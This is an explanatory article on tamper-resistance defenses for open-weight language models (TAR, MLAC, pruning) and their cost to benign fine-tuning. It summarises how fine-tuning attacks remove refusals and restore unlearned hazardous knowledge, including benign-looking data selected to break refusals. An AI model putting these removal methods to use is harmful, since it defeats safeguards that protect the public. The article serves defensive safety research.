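# The Trade-off Between Tamper Resistance and Benign Fine-Tuning in Open-Weight Language Models

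## What users do with open weights and what tamper resistance asks of them

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually add safeguards, which are properties of the model that prevent misuse, such as refusing to help build a bomb or lacking detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. But users can remove these safeguards with further training. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, and researchers have proposed dozens of defenses to increase it.

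The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard. They want a model that knows their company's products or fits on a laptop. A defense against harmful fine-tuning (further training to remove a safeguard or teach a prohibited ability) can also interfere with benign fine-tuning (further training on a permitted task, with no intent to weaken safeguards). Stronger defenses may further limit what ordinary users can do with the weights.

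Developers of closed models mostly avoid this problem because they run the model on their own computers, where they can filter its answers, watch for abuse and withdraw a bad release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that none of these safeguards carries over to open weights, because users can switch off any filter that comes with the download and nobody can recall the copies. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

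### What people do with downloaded weights

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, gives a fair picture of what people do with open weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models there and sorts the derived ones into fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants at the time. People had made eighteen of these directly from it, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization.

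Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. At each step, the training program computes the error on a small batch of text, and an optimizer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is the most flexible option, but it also needs the most memory, since the computer must hold the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records at once.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer computing resources than updating all of a model's weights. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose low-rank product is added to them. These matrices fit in a separate file, called an adapter, which people can share and swap. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) counted 8,530 adapter repositories for seven popular models on 24 November 2026. The median adapter file for an eight-billion-parameter model was 160 MiB, about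 a hundredth of the model's size at 16-bit precision.

Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, often 4 bits each instead of 16, which cuts the memory the model needs to roughly a quarter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a fivefold rise in quantization among downloaded models and a new layer of intermediaries who quantize and repackage other developers' work. Many users therefore never use the file that the original developer released.

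Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training, most simply by averaging them. Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivatives. People often merge models that strangers fine-tuned. For example, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) draws on a pool of 958 adapters that users had uploaded for a single Llama model.

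### Safeguards, and why ordinary ones come off

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals or reward it for refusing. The model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining, the initial training on a large part of the internet. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal training changes only how this knowledge reaches the output. They took models that gave unsafe answers to almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style opening then cut the unsafe answers by 50% without changing the weights, which suggests that the fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's ability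 to recognize a harmful request.

Other explanations are also consistent with this. One, which *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops, is that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens (word fragments) of the response. Another, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) takes up, is that any disturbance lets the model rebound like a spring toward its pretrained behavior, because pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training.

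Knowledge restriction removes or suppresses what the model knows about a hazardous field, usually through "unlearning", which is further training that raises the model's errors on that field while a second part of the objective, the retain loss, preserves ordinary abilities. Often the knowledge is only suppressed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to block the display of the target knowledge without removing it. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), one standard unlearning method lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a multiple-choice biosecurity test from 64.8% to 38.9%, and 25 steps of LoRA training on a set of 100 questions brought it back to 61.0%. This quick recovery also suggests suppression, since a model could hardly learn that much biology from nothing in 25 steps.

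Developers can also filter the hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a model trained on filtered data that was over ten times more resistant to learning biohazard capabilities than models with baseline defenses added after pretraining. But filtering doesn't guarantee resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a case in which the measured harmful information is zero at release and the capability still returns after a single gradient step. A model trained on filtered data can also still use hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt.

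Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training and unlearning fail after dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The best purpose-built defenses last several hundred steps when outsiders attack them, although the papers introducing these defenses often report thousands. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Four conditions for a defense

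*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) offers a widely useful definition of successful tamper resistance. It assumes an attacker who has harmful training data but a compute budget too small to train a comparable model from scratch. A protected model (one with a tamper-resistance defense) is "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

Let $f$ score the harmfulness of a model's answers, let $\phi$ be the highest score that the defender will accept, and let $M^*_t$ be the protected model after $t$ steps of harmful training. Strong resistance means that $f(M^*_t) \le \phi$ for every $t$. Weak resistance means only that raising the score above $\phi$ takes many steps, ideally more than the attacker can run.

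*Stability.* At release, the protected model $M^*_0$ should perform about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended model $M_0$. That is, $g(M^*_0) \approx g(M_0)$, where $g$ measures capability.

*Generalization.* The defender will not have the attacker's data, so a defense built with one set of harmful examples must also work against a different set. That set may come from the same domain, such as other toxic text, or from another domain, which is harder to defend against. For example, a defense built with toxic text may have to resist fine-tuning on harmful question answering.

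*Trainability* requires the protected model to reach about the same performance on a harmless dataset as the undefended model, in about the same number of steps. If the two models need $t_1$ and $t_2$ steps, then $|t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$ should hold, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The paper adds that the test task must be one the model does badly at first, because otherwise there is nothing to learn and a model that cannot learn will pass.

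The paper calls trainability optional, since a defense that blocks all training still stops the attacker. It then warns, in a single sentence, that without trainability there would be strong social pressure to undo defenses for harmless reasons. This warning deserves more attention. Suppose a hospital's programmers find that a protected model cannot learn their record format. They now have a good reason to look for a way around the defense, as does everyone else with a harmless task the model can't learn. Some of these people will be more skilled than most attackers. If one of them succeeds and uploads the unlocked copy, the attacker can download it and skip the training.

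Trainability therefore seems to be more than optional. When a defense is weak, poor trainability gives more people a reason to break it. A strong defense avoids this problem because nobody can undo it, but the same users will then choose another model.

In the paper's own demonstration, a defense satisfies some conditions but not this one. The experimenters trained Llama-2-7B-chat to produce refusals while increasing its error on harmful answers, then attacked it with 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After 75 steps its answers scored 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model before any attack, and the defense had barely raised its error on ordinary text. But the defended model also failed to learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. Its resistance was also weak, since a slightly higher learning rate was enough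 to teach it the harmful behavior.

### The designer's problem

The conditions become easier to compare as a single optimization problem. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the undefended model and $\theta$ for those of the protected one. Let $A$ be the set of attacks within the attacker's budget and $B$ a set of benign fine-tuning runs of fixed length. The designer looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{a \in A}\ S(a(\theta))$$

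subject to

$$C(\theta_0) - C(\theta) \le \varepsilon_C \quad \text{and} \quad P_b(b(\theta_0)) - P_b(b(\theta)) \le \varepsilon_B \ \text{ for every } b \in B.$$

$S$ is safety after the worst attack, $C$ is general capability at release, and $P_b$ is performance on the task that run $b$ teaches. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the losses the designer will tolerate. Because the length of the runs is fixed, slow learning counts as a loss. The set $A$ should also include the benign runs, because an innocent user can disable a safeguard too.

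If any of the three quantities is left out, a useless model scores best. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer can get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. An attacker with a normal budget could not extract bioweapons advice from that model and might as well train a new one from scratch. Only the limit on lost capability rules out this approach. If that limit stays but the one on benign fine-tuning is dropped, the best-scoring model can be one that works well as downloaded but learns nothing afterwards, which is close to what the Llama-2 demonstration produced. Without the safety term, the undefended model is already optimal.

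In practice, the third quantity, how well the model will learn a permitted task later, tends to be left out. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks by minimizing a weighted sum of a tamper-resistance loss and a retain loss, and neither loss measures this quantity.

Researchers usually fill in $S$ and $C$ with standard benchmarks. Tamirisa and colleagues use MMLU, WMDP and MT-Bench, among others, while Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, a common test suite for attacks and defenses, report their main results with MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT:

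- MMLU measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions across 57 tasks.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU that tests general knowledge and reasoning.
- WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; after knowledge restriction a low score is the goal, and guessing gives 25%.
- MT-Bench measures conversational ability over several turns, with a language model as the grader.
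- StrongREJECT scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are, so higher means more harmful.

All five score a model without training it further. Adaptability is how well, how fast and how stably a protected model learns permitted tasks. Measuring it requires training the protected model and the undefended model on the same task and comparing the results.

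### What the user may pay

The most visible drawback of tamper resistance is that users download a weaker model. Hossain and colleagues tested a public version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the TAR defense, and it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of the gap, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

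Slow or unstable training is harder to spot because general benchmarks at release don't reveal it, and it appears only after the user has collected data and paid for computing time. The protected model may need many more steps than an undefended one, level off at a lower score, or fail partway through training. The user may well blame the data or the learning rate before suspecting the defense.

Benign fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. This is a failure of protection rather than a side effect of it, since models without tamper resistance have the same problem. But it affects benign users, who may deploy a fine-tuned model to customers believing it still refuses what the original refused. Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples can be enough to undo refusals. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover restricted knowledge after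 fine-tuning on data that contains none of it.

Quantization, which rounds the weights, may damage a protected model's abilities more than it would damage the original's, or it may remove the safeguard unnoticed. Merging may fail because the defense has moved the weights too far from those of the other models, or it may succeed but weaken the protection. Casper and colleagues list both operations among the changes known to impair safety, and report that when they wrote, nobody had studied them adversarially alongside tamper-resistance methods.

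## Whether training can tell harmful updates from benign ones

A defense avoids the trade-off only if it can slow harmful fine-tuning without slowing benign fine-tuning. Both use the same procedure, which adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss (its error on the training text), whatever the user's purpose. A developer who has published the weights cannot inspect the user's data or change the training code. A defense can therefore be selective only if harmful and benign data change the weights in different directions.

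### The effect of a harmful step on benign loss

Let $L_H(\theta)$ be the loss on harmful examples and $L_B(\theta)$ the loss on a benign task, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The gradients $g_H$ and $g_B$ point in the directions in which these losses rise fastest, so gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way. One step of harmful training with step size $\eta$ gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_H.$$

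For a small step, the benign loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement of the weights:

$$L_B(\theta') - L_B(\theta) \approx \langle g_B,\ \theta' - \theta\rangle = -\eta\,\langle g_H, g_B\rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle g_H, g_B\rangle$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so its sign depends only on the angle.

If the inner product of the harmful and benign gradients is positive (an angle below 90 degrees), a harmful step also lowers the benign loss. The two kinds of training then make some of the same changes to the model, and a defense that blocks those changes also blocks some benign learning. Because the inner product is symmetric, a benign step also lowers the harmful loss, so a user with no harmful intent can move the model toward harmful behavior.

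If the dot product of the harmful and benign gradients is zero, the harmful step leaves the benign loss unchanged to first order. This favors the defender, who can block the harmful direction and leave the benign one alone.

If the gradients for the harmful and benign tasks have a negative dot product, training on the harmful task makes the model worse at the benign one. A defense called SEAM tries to create this conflict deliberately, so that an attacker who trains the model on harmful data ruins it.

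Two gradients need not be nearly at right angles, as two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would be, and the angle between them changes as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider a benign task whose gradient starts out nearly at right angles to the few directions on which safety depends. They prove that if the curvature of the benign loss couples the gradient to those directions, the training path bends toward them. Early in training, movement along those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of safety with the fourth power. An angle measured when the model is released therefore describes only the first steps of fine-tuning.

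### A tenfold slowdown in two dimensions

A small example shows how much the angle matters. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the harmful gradient points along the horizontal axis. A defense shrinks all movement along that axis tenfold and leaves vertical movement alone. A benign gradient of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$ to the harmful one has components $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. Without the defense, one step lowers the benign loss by $\eta$. With the defense, it lowers the loss by

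$$\eta\,(0.1\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi) = \eta\,(1 - 0.9\cos^2\varphi).$$

The benign user keeps 77.5% of the progress at 60 degrees, where the squared cosine is 0.25, and about 21% at 20 degrees, where it is 0.883.

| Angle between the gradients | Benign progress kept | Steps needed for the same first-order progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10% | 10 times as many |
| 20° | 21% | 4.9 times |
| 45° | 55% | 1.8 times |
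| 60° | 78% | 1.3 times |
| 90° | 100% | no more |

These figures cover only the start of training. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, the user at 60 degrees would make quick progress vertically, until almost all the remaining error lay along the axis that the defense has slowed. The loss would then fall at a tenth of the usual speed.

A tenfold slowdown also gives little protection. The best purpose-built defenses already outlast ordinary safety training by roughly that factor, according to Casper and colleagues' figures. A defender who wants more has to shrink the harmful direction further, which blocks almost all fine-tuning progress for the user at 20 degrees but doesn't affect the user at 90 degrees.

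With many weights and several suppressed directions, the formula becomes $1 - 0.9s$, where $s$ is the share of the benign gradient's squared length that lies within those directions. $s$ tends to be larger when a defender has to suppress more directions.

The angle between harmful and benign updates is likely to be small in dual-use fields. A laboratory that wants a model to help design vaccines might train it on papers about how viruses enter cells and evade immunity. Someone who wants a more dangerous virus would choose many of the same papers. If both users train on the same file with the same settings, the angle is zero and the runs are identical, so no defense in the weights can stop one and allow the other. For an update from training on a company's refund policy, the angle is probably much closer to 90 degrees. A selective defense would then mainly hinder legitimate virologists, and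 a test that averages over arithmetic, summarization and customer service would barely detect this. Adaptability tests for a biology safeguard should therefore include harmless biology.

### Benign examples that resemble harmful ones

The same inner product can help find benign training data that weakens a model's refusals. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, for such examples. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first complied with none of their 520 harmful test requests.

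One of their methods compares gradients. It takes ten harmful requests with compliant answers, averages the gradients to get $g_{\text{harm}}$, and does the same with safe answers to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. Each benign example $z$ then receives the score

$$\langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

The other method selects the benign examples whose representations (the model's internal activations at the end of each example) are closest to those of harmful examples.

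Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples led the model to comply fully with 13.0% of the harmful requests. Compliance was 66.5% with the 100 highest-scoring examples by gradient and 71.0% with the 100 closest by representation. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected harmless data did about as much damage as harmful data. Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic, and rewriting the answers in a random sample as lists raised compliance from 13.0% to 55.5%. He and colleagues conjecture that such examples teach the model to open with "1." where it would otherwise have opened with an apology.

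This evidence that benign and harmful updates overlap is less straightforward than it looks. When Alpaca examples were ranked only by similarity to the harmful gradient, the 100 least similar produced 53.1% compliance and the 100 most similar produced 46.6%. The ranking worked only after similarity to the safe answers was subtracted, which brought compliance for the lowest-ranked group down to 3.8%. The harmful and safe answers respond to the same requests, so the subtraction probably removes what they have in common and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

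The measured overlaps were also small, with cosines to the harmful gradient of about 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems) and −0.04 for random selections. Under the formula above, a defense that shrank the harmful direction tenfold would leave a user who trains on lists with 99.8% of their first-order progress. This small overlap is encouraging for adaptability but less so for safety, because the failure of the one-sided ranking suggests that much of the damage comes through directions other than the average harmful gradient.

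Later results are similar. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to a harmful gradient, and 52.7% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples. That one-sided comparison had already proved unreliable, but with a different selection method the figure was still 66.7%. Choosing examples that less closely resemble harmful data seems to reduce the loss of safety without preventing it.

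None of these experiments taught the models hazardous knowledge. A hundred shopping lists contain no instructions for making weapons, so the models had already learned whatever they revealed afterward. The experiments show that benign training can bring out abilities a model already has, but they do not measure the angle between the weight updates that teach harmless biology and those that teach dangerous biology.

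### Directions that serve both kinds of learning

If safety depended on its own set of directions in the weights, a defender could protect those and let fine-tuning change the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterward and extracted the directions of greatest change. They did this for both the developers' alignment training and a narrower training run on safe answers alone.

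They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the extracted directions. These directions preserved more of the gains in both math and harmfulness than random directions that retained the same share of the update. Training along the extracted directions seems to have a large effect regardless of what it teaches.

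The reverse test is closer to what a defense would do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the extracted directions. Math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing these lowered math accuracy more and made the model no safer.

This experiment is more relevant to adaptability than a test of refusals alone, because the models did learn something: full fine-tuning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy from 47% to 61%. Still, the result rules out only a simple kind of separation, in which a flat subspace contains safety and little else. The harmful data again taught models to answer harmful requests, so the experiment does not show whether specialist knowledge would be easier or harder to separate.

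### Many routes to harmful behavior

A defender also needs to know how many directions of weight change to block. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) confined harmful training of Llama-3.1-8B to a small, randomly chosen part of the space of possible weight changes, and did this eight times with different random choices. Each time, more than 65% of the trained model's answers to harmful requests were rated harmful. The eight weight changes were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines below 0.01.

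The right angles are expected, since random choices in such a large space almost always produce them. The more important result is that every choice contained a route to harmful behavior. If that holds generally, a defender who blocks one or a few routes leaves the attacker with many others. Blocking nearly all of them would mean slowing movement in most of the space, including the directions benign tasks need. In the formula above, $s$ would then approach 1, and every user would make only about 10% of normal progress.

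That last step is an inference, because Lu and colleagues did not measure how much the harmful routes overlap with benign ones. They also attacked a model with ordinary safety training, whereas a tamper-resistance defense might close many routes at once by changing something they all depend on. Their harmful data trained the model to comply, but a model may have far fewer routes to knowledge it never learned.

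In one test, a defense could not have used the size of an update to tell harmful training from benign training. Harmful training with a penalty on distance from the original weights raised the share of harmful answers from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Ordinary training on a sentiment task moved the weights by more than 2. A limit on distance would therefore have hindered the benign user before the harmful one.

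*Safety Anchor* shows that it is possible to limit harmful updates while allowing benign ones when someone other than the attacker controls the training. Its method adds a term to the loss that keeps the model's final internal state on a few harmful requests close to its original value. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the average share of harmful answers was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% after standard training. Average performance on four benign tasks was about the same (78.2% and 78.1%). But a user who has downloaded the weights can leave out the extra term, so an open-weight developer would have to build the same selectivity into the weights before release.

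### A separable mechanism for harmful answers

The best evidence that training might be able to tell harmful updates from benign ones comes from a study of which weights a model uses when it gives harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted small numbers of weights and measured which abilities the model lost.

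They began by disabling a model's refusals and collecting its answers to 412 harmful requests. For each weight $W_{ij}$ they then computed

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

averaged over the harmful answers, where $L$ is the loss on the answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, which is the same first-order approximation as before with a deletion in place of a training step. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce harmful answers. The experimenters also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, exempted the ones that mattered most there, and set the remaining high scorers to zero. These made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion.

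In the hardest of the main tests, the experimenters disabled refusals and started each reply with a compliant opening. The deletions then reduced the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as measured by StrongREJECT, by 82%, while its score on a trivia test fell by at most five percentage points. Harmfulness fell by 95% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 91% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size did almost nothing. Weights identified from malware answers alone also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer appear to rely on some of the same weights.

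The pruned models kept their ordinary abilities fairly well. The pruned Llama model's trivia score fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a group of reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

The damage was much greater close to forbidden topics. On harmless questions about personal finance, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused only 1.4% of them, although it apologized before answering in 73% of cases. These results match the prediction for dual-use fields, with finance in place of virology, that a defense can show little harm on general benchmarks and still make a model much less useful to people who work close to the prohibited subject. However, the results cover only the models' answers at release, not how well the models learn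 finance afterward.

Safety training seems to create much of the separation. Orgad and colleagues pruned OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of its development, each time disabling refusals and allowing a loss of up to ten points on the trivia test. Pruning removed 38.5% of the model's harmfulness after supervised training on example answers, and 94.1% after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The separation also grew with size among the Qwen models, which showed none at 1.5 billion parameters and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion. If training does have this effect, developers might be able to train models whose harmful and benign abilities are easier to separate.

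### Whether the separation survives fine-tuning

The experimenters fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly with LoRA adapters to simulate training by a user with no harmful intent. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, on which lower scores are safer.

| Model | Unpruned, after Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
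| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

The Llama result is impressive, but pruning helped the larger models less, even though their harmful weights were easier to separate before training. The test shows that pruning can protect a safeguard from some benign training, but it did not measure how well the pruned models learned Dolly's tasks.

Deliberate attacks were more successful. Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, although a separate grader judged the answers less useful to a malicious user than those of unpruned models. *Safety Anchor* suggests that this happens because, after the weights a model currently uses for harmful answers are deleted, training can still produce such answers through other weights. Therefore, even if the weights used for harmful answers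 can be cleanly separated from the rest in the released model, the harmful and benign updates that users make later may not be.

Another experiment in the pruning study, on emergent misalignment, comes closer to selective learning. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The experimenters deleted weights associated with this spread before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behavior, but it spread less to other subjects. A change made before training can therefore reduce one effect of fine-tuning while allowing another. However, the training data did not directly reward the spread. An attacker trains for the harmful behavior itself, which puts far more pressure on the defense.

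Knowledge may be harder to separate than the willingness or ability to answer. Orgad and colleagues could not isolate the weights behind factual recall using the same method. As they deleted more of the weights it identified, trivia scores and harmful answers declined roughly in proportion. The recovery after 30 harmful examples also suggests that pruning had left most of the models' hazardous knowledge in place.

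This matters most for knowledge restriction, where the attacker wants to teach the model facts it lacks and the benign user may want to teach it neighboring ones. The trivia experiment gives some reason to expect that the hazardous and harmless facts would share weights. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment deleted facts that models already had and did not compare a hazardous field with the harmless subjects around it. A direct test would train one copy of a protected model on hazardous virology and another on ordinary virology, then compare how much more slowly each learned than the undefended model did on the same data.

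## Training against simulated attacks

A developer who wants a model to resist harmful training but not benign training has to build that difference into the weights before release. One way to do this is to simulate attacks on the model during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful data, as an attacker would, checks how much the copy learned, and changes the original so that the same attack would achieve less. After enough rounds, the model may also resist attacks that the developer never tried.

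A model that cannot learn anything would also pass this check, so the developer adds a loss that preserves ordinary abilities. What users can later do with the model depends largely on what that loss covers.

### Blocking one task and keeping another

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced this approach with a method called MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring). Despite the title, harmful training does not ruin the model. The goal is that an attacker gains nothing by starting from the pretrained model instead of a network with random weights. For a harmful dataset $D_n$ with $n$ examples, the attacker's advantage is

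$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f} M(f(\theta_r, D_n)),$$

where $f$ ranges over the attacker's training recipes, $M$ is performance on the harmful task and $\theta_r$ stands for random weights. The defense succeeds if the advantage is zero or less.

MLAC consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps. MLAC also tunes the attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack as strong as possible. The outer loop then updates the original weights:

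$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell_d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_h^{k}\Big).$$

Here $\ell_d$ is the loss on a permitted task before any attack, and $\ell_h^k$ is the loss on the harmful task after $k$ attack steps. The minus sign means each update raises the attacker's loss. Without $\ell_d$, the outer loop could succeed by erasing everything the network had learned.

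When the harmful task has only two possible answers, a model can also reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker can simply reverse its answers. MLAC therefore lets the simulated attacker rescale the outputs before the loss is computed.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a random network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

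The test attackers could try 50 training recipes, with up to 1,000 steps each. A defense that simulated only 16 steps held them to roughly the performance of a random network, whatever the size of their dataset. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating any later training, had no apparent effect on the attackers' performance.

The protected model also learned to identify professions from a few examples better than the original BERT-tiny. But the comparison favored the protected model, because MLAC had already trained it on that task with other biographies. The experiment shows that a model's weights can block one task and allow another, even when both use the same text. Henderson and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a user could teach the model a new task.

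MLAC did not carry over well to larger models. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a comparison for their own method, TAR. The biosecurity version scored 49.1% on MMLU, compared with 67.3% for the undefended model, and attacks still brought its accuracy on hazardous biology questions back to 50.6% on average. Part of the problem was that raising the attacker's loss without limit made training diverge, so they had to cap the loss. Even with the cap, the model learned to disrupt only the first few attack steps, after which the attacker recovered.

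### How TAR works

TAR begins by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For knowledge restriction, this safeguard is Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that its hidden states (internal activations) on hazardous text point toward those vectors, while continuing normal training on other text. Random Mapping lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Without the rest of TAR, fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy back to an average of 61.6%. To protect refusals, TAR starts from the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has.

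TAR then simulates attacks by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps in each round. The biosecurity version uses six attacks, which combine three data recipes with two learning rates. All six update every weight, and TAR was uneven at resisting attacks that train adapters instead. One recipe starts with ordinary text and switches to restricted text partway through. Tamirisa and colleagues added it because this kind of attack had broken an earlier version. With the addition, such attacks recovered 29.7% accuracy, down from 58.7%. A developer who overlooks one kind of attack can therefore leave a large gap in the defense.

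TAR then measures the attacked copy at intervals along its 64 steps, using restricted text that the simulated attacker did not train on. For knowledge restriction, the loss rewards high entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, which is greatest when the model assigns every token the same probability. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum entropy is $\log(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$, so the objective cannot grow without limit as MLAC's did. Training with this objective eventually kept the simulated attacker's loss high for all 64 steps. For refusals, TAR uses the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which falls as the attacked copy comes to favor a refusal over a harmful answer.

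The original model then has to learn from what happened to the copy. Write the attacked weights as $\theta + \delta(\theta)$, where $\delta$ is the total change that the attack made. An exact gradient would need to account for how $\delta$ varies with the starting weights, and that would mean differentiating through 64 steps of training. TAR treats $\delta$ as a constant instead:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \delta(\theta)) \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big|_{\theta + \delta}.$$

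The method computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. This saves enough computation to make the method feasible for a model with eight billion parameters, although it still requires eight large GPUs.

The retain loss is meant to preserve everything else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

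Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token error on permitted text $x$, and $h$ denotes the hidden states. The squared term penalizes the model when its hidden states on permitted text drift from those of a reference model, even if its answers have not changed. Each update minimizes $\lambda_{\text{TR}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where the $\lambda$ weights balance the two losses. Training lasts 750 rounds for knowledge restriction and 100 for refusals.

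### What TAR does to ordinary abilities

Each part of this procedure can damage the model. Random Mapping scrambles the model's hidden states on restricted text, and harmless text on similar subjects probably produces similar hidden states. Random Mapping alone lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 59.7%.

The entropy loss may affect a wider range of harmless biology, because much of the restricted training text is not hazardous. It includes a general biology dataset and passages from a large public text collection that a language model labeled as cellular biology. TAR trains the model to become as uncertain as possible about such text after someone fine-tunes on it. A biologist fine-tuning the model for a harmless project would probably encounter this effect, because harmful and benign updates overlap in dual-use fields.

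The gradient approximation could also cause damage. An update that raises entropy at the attacked weights may do something different at the released weights, which are the ones most people use. Only the retain loss protects ordinary abilities there, and it covers only the kinds of text that the developer samples.

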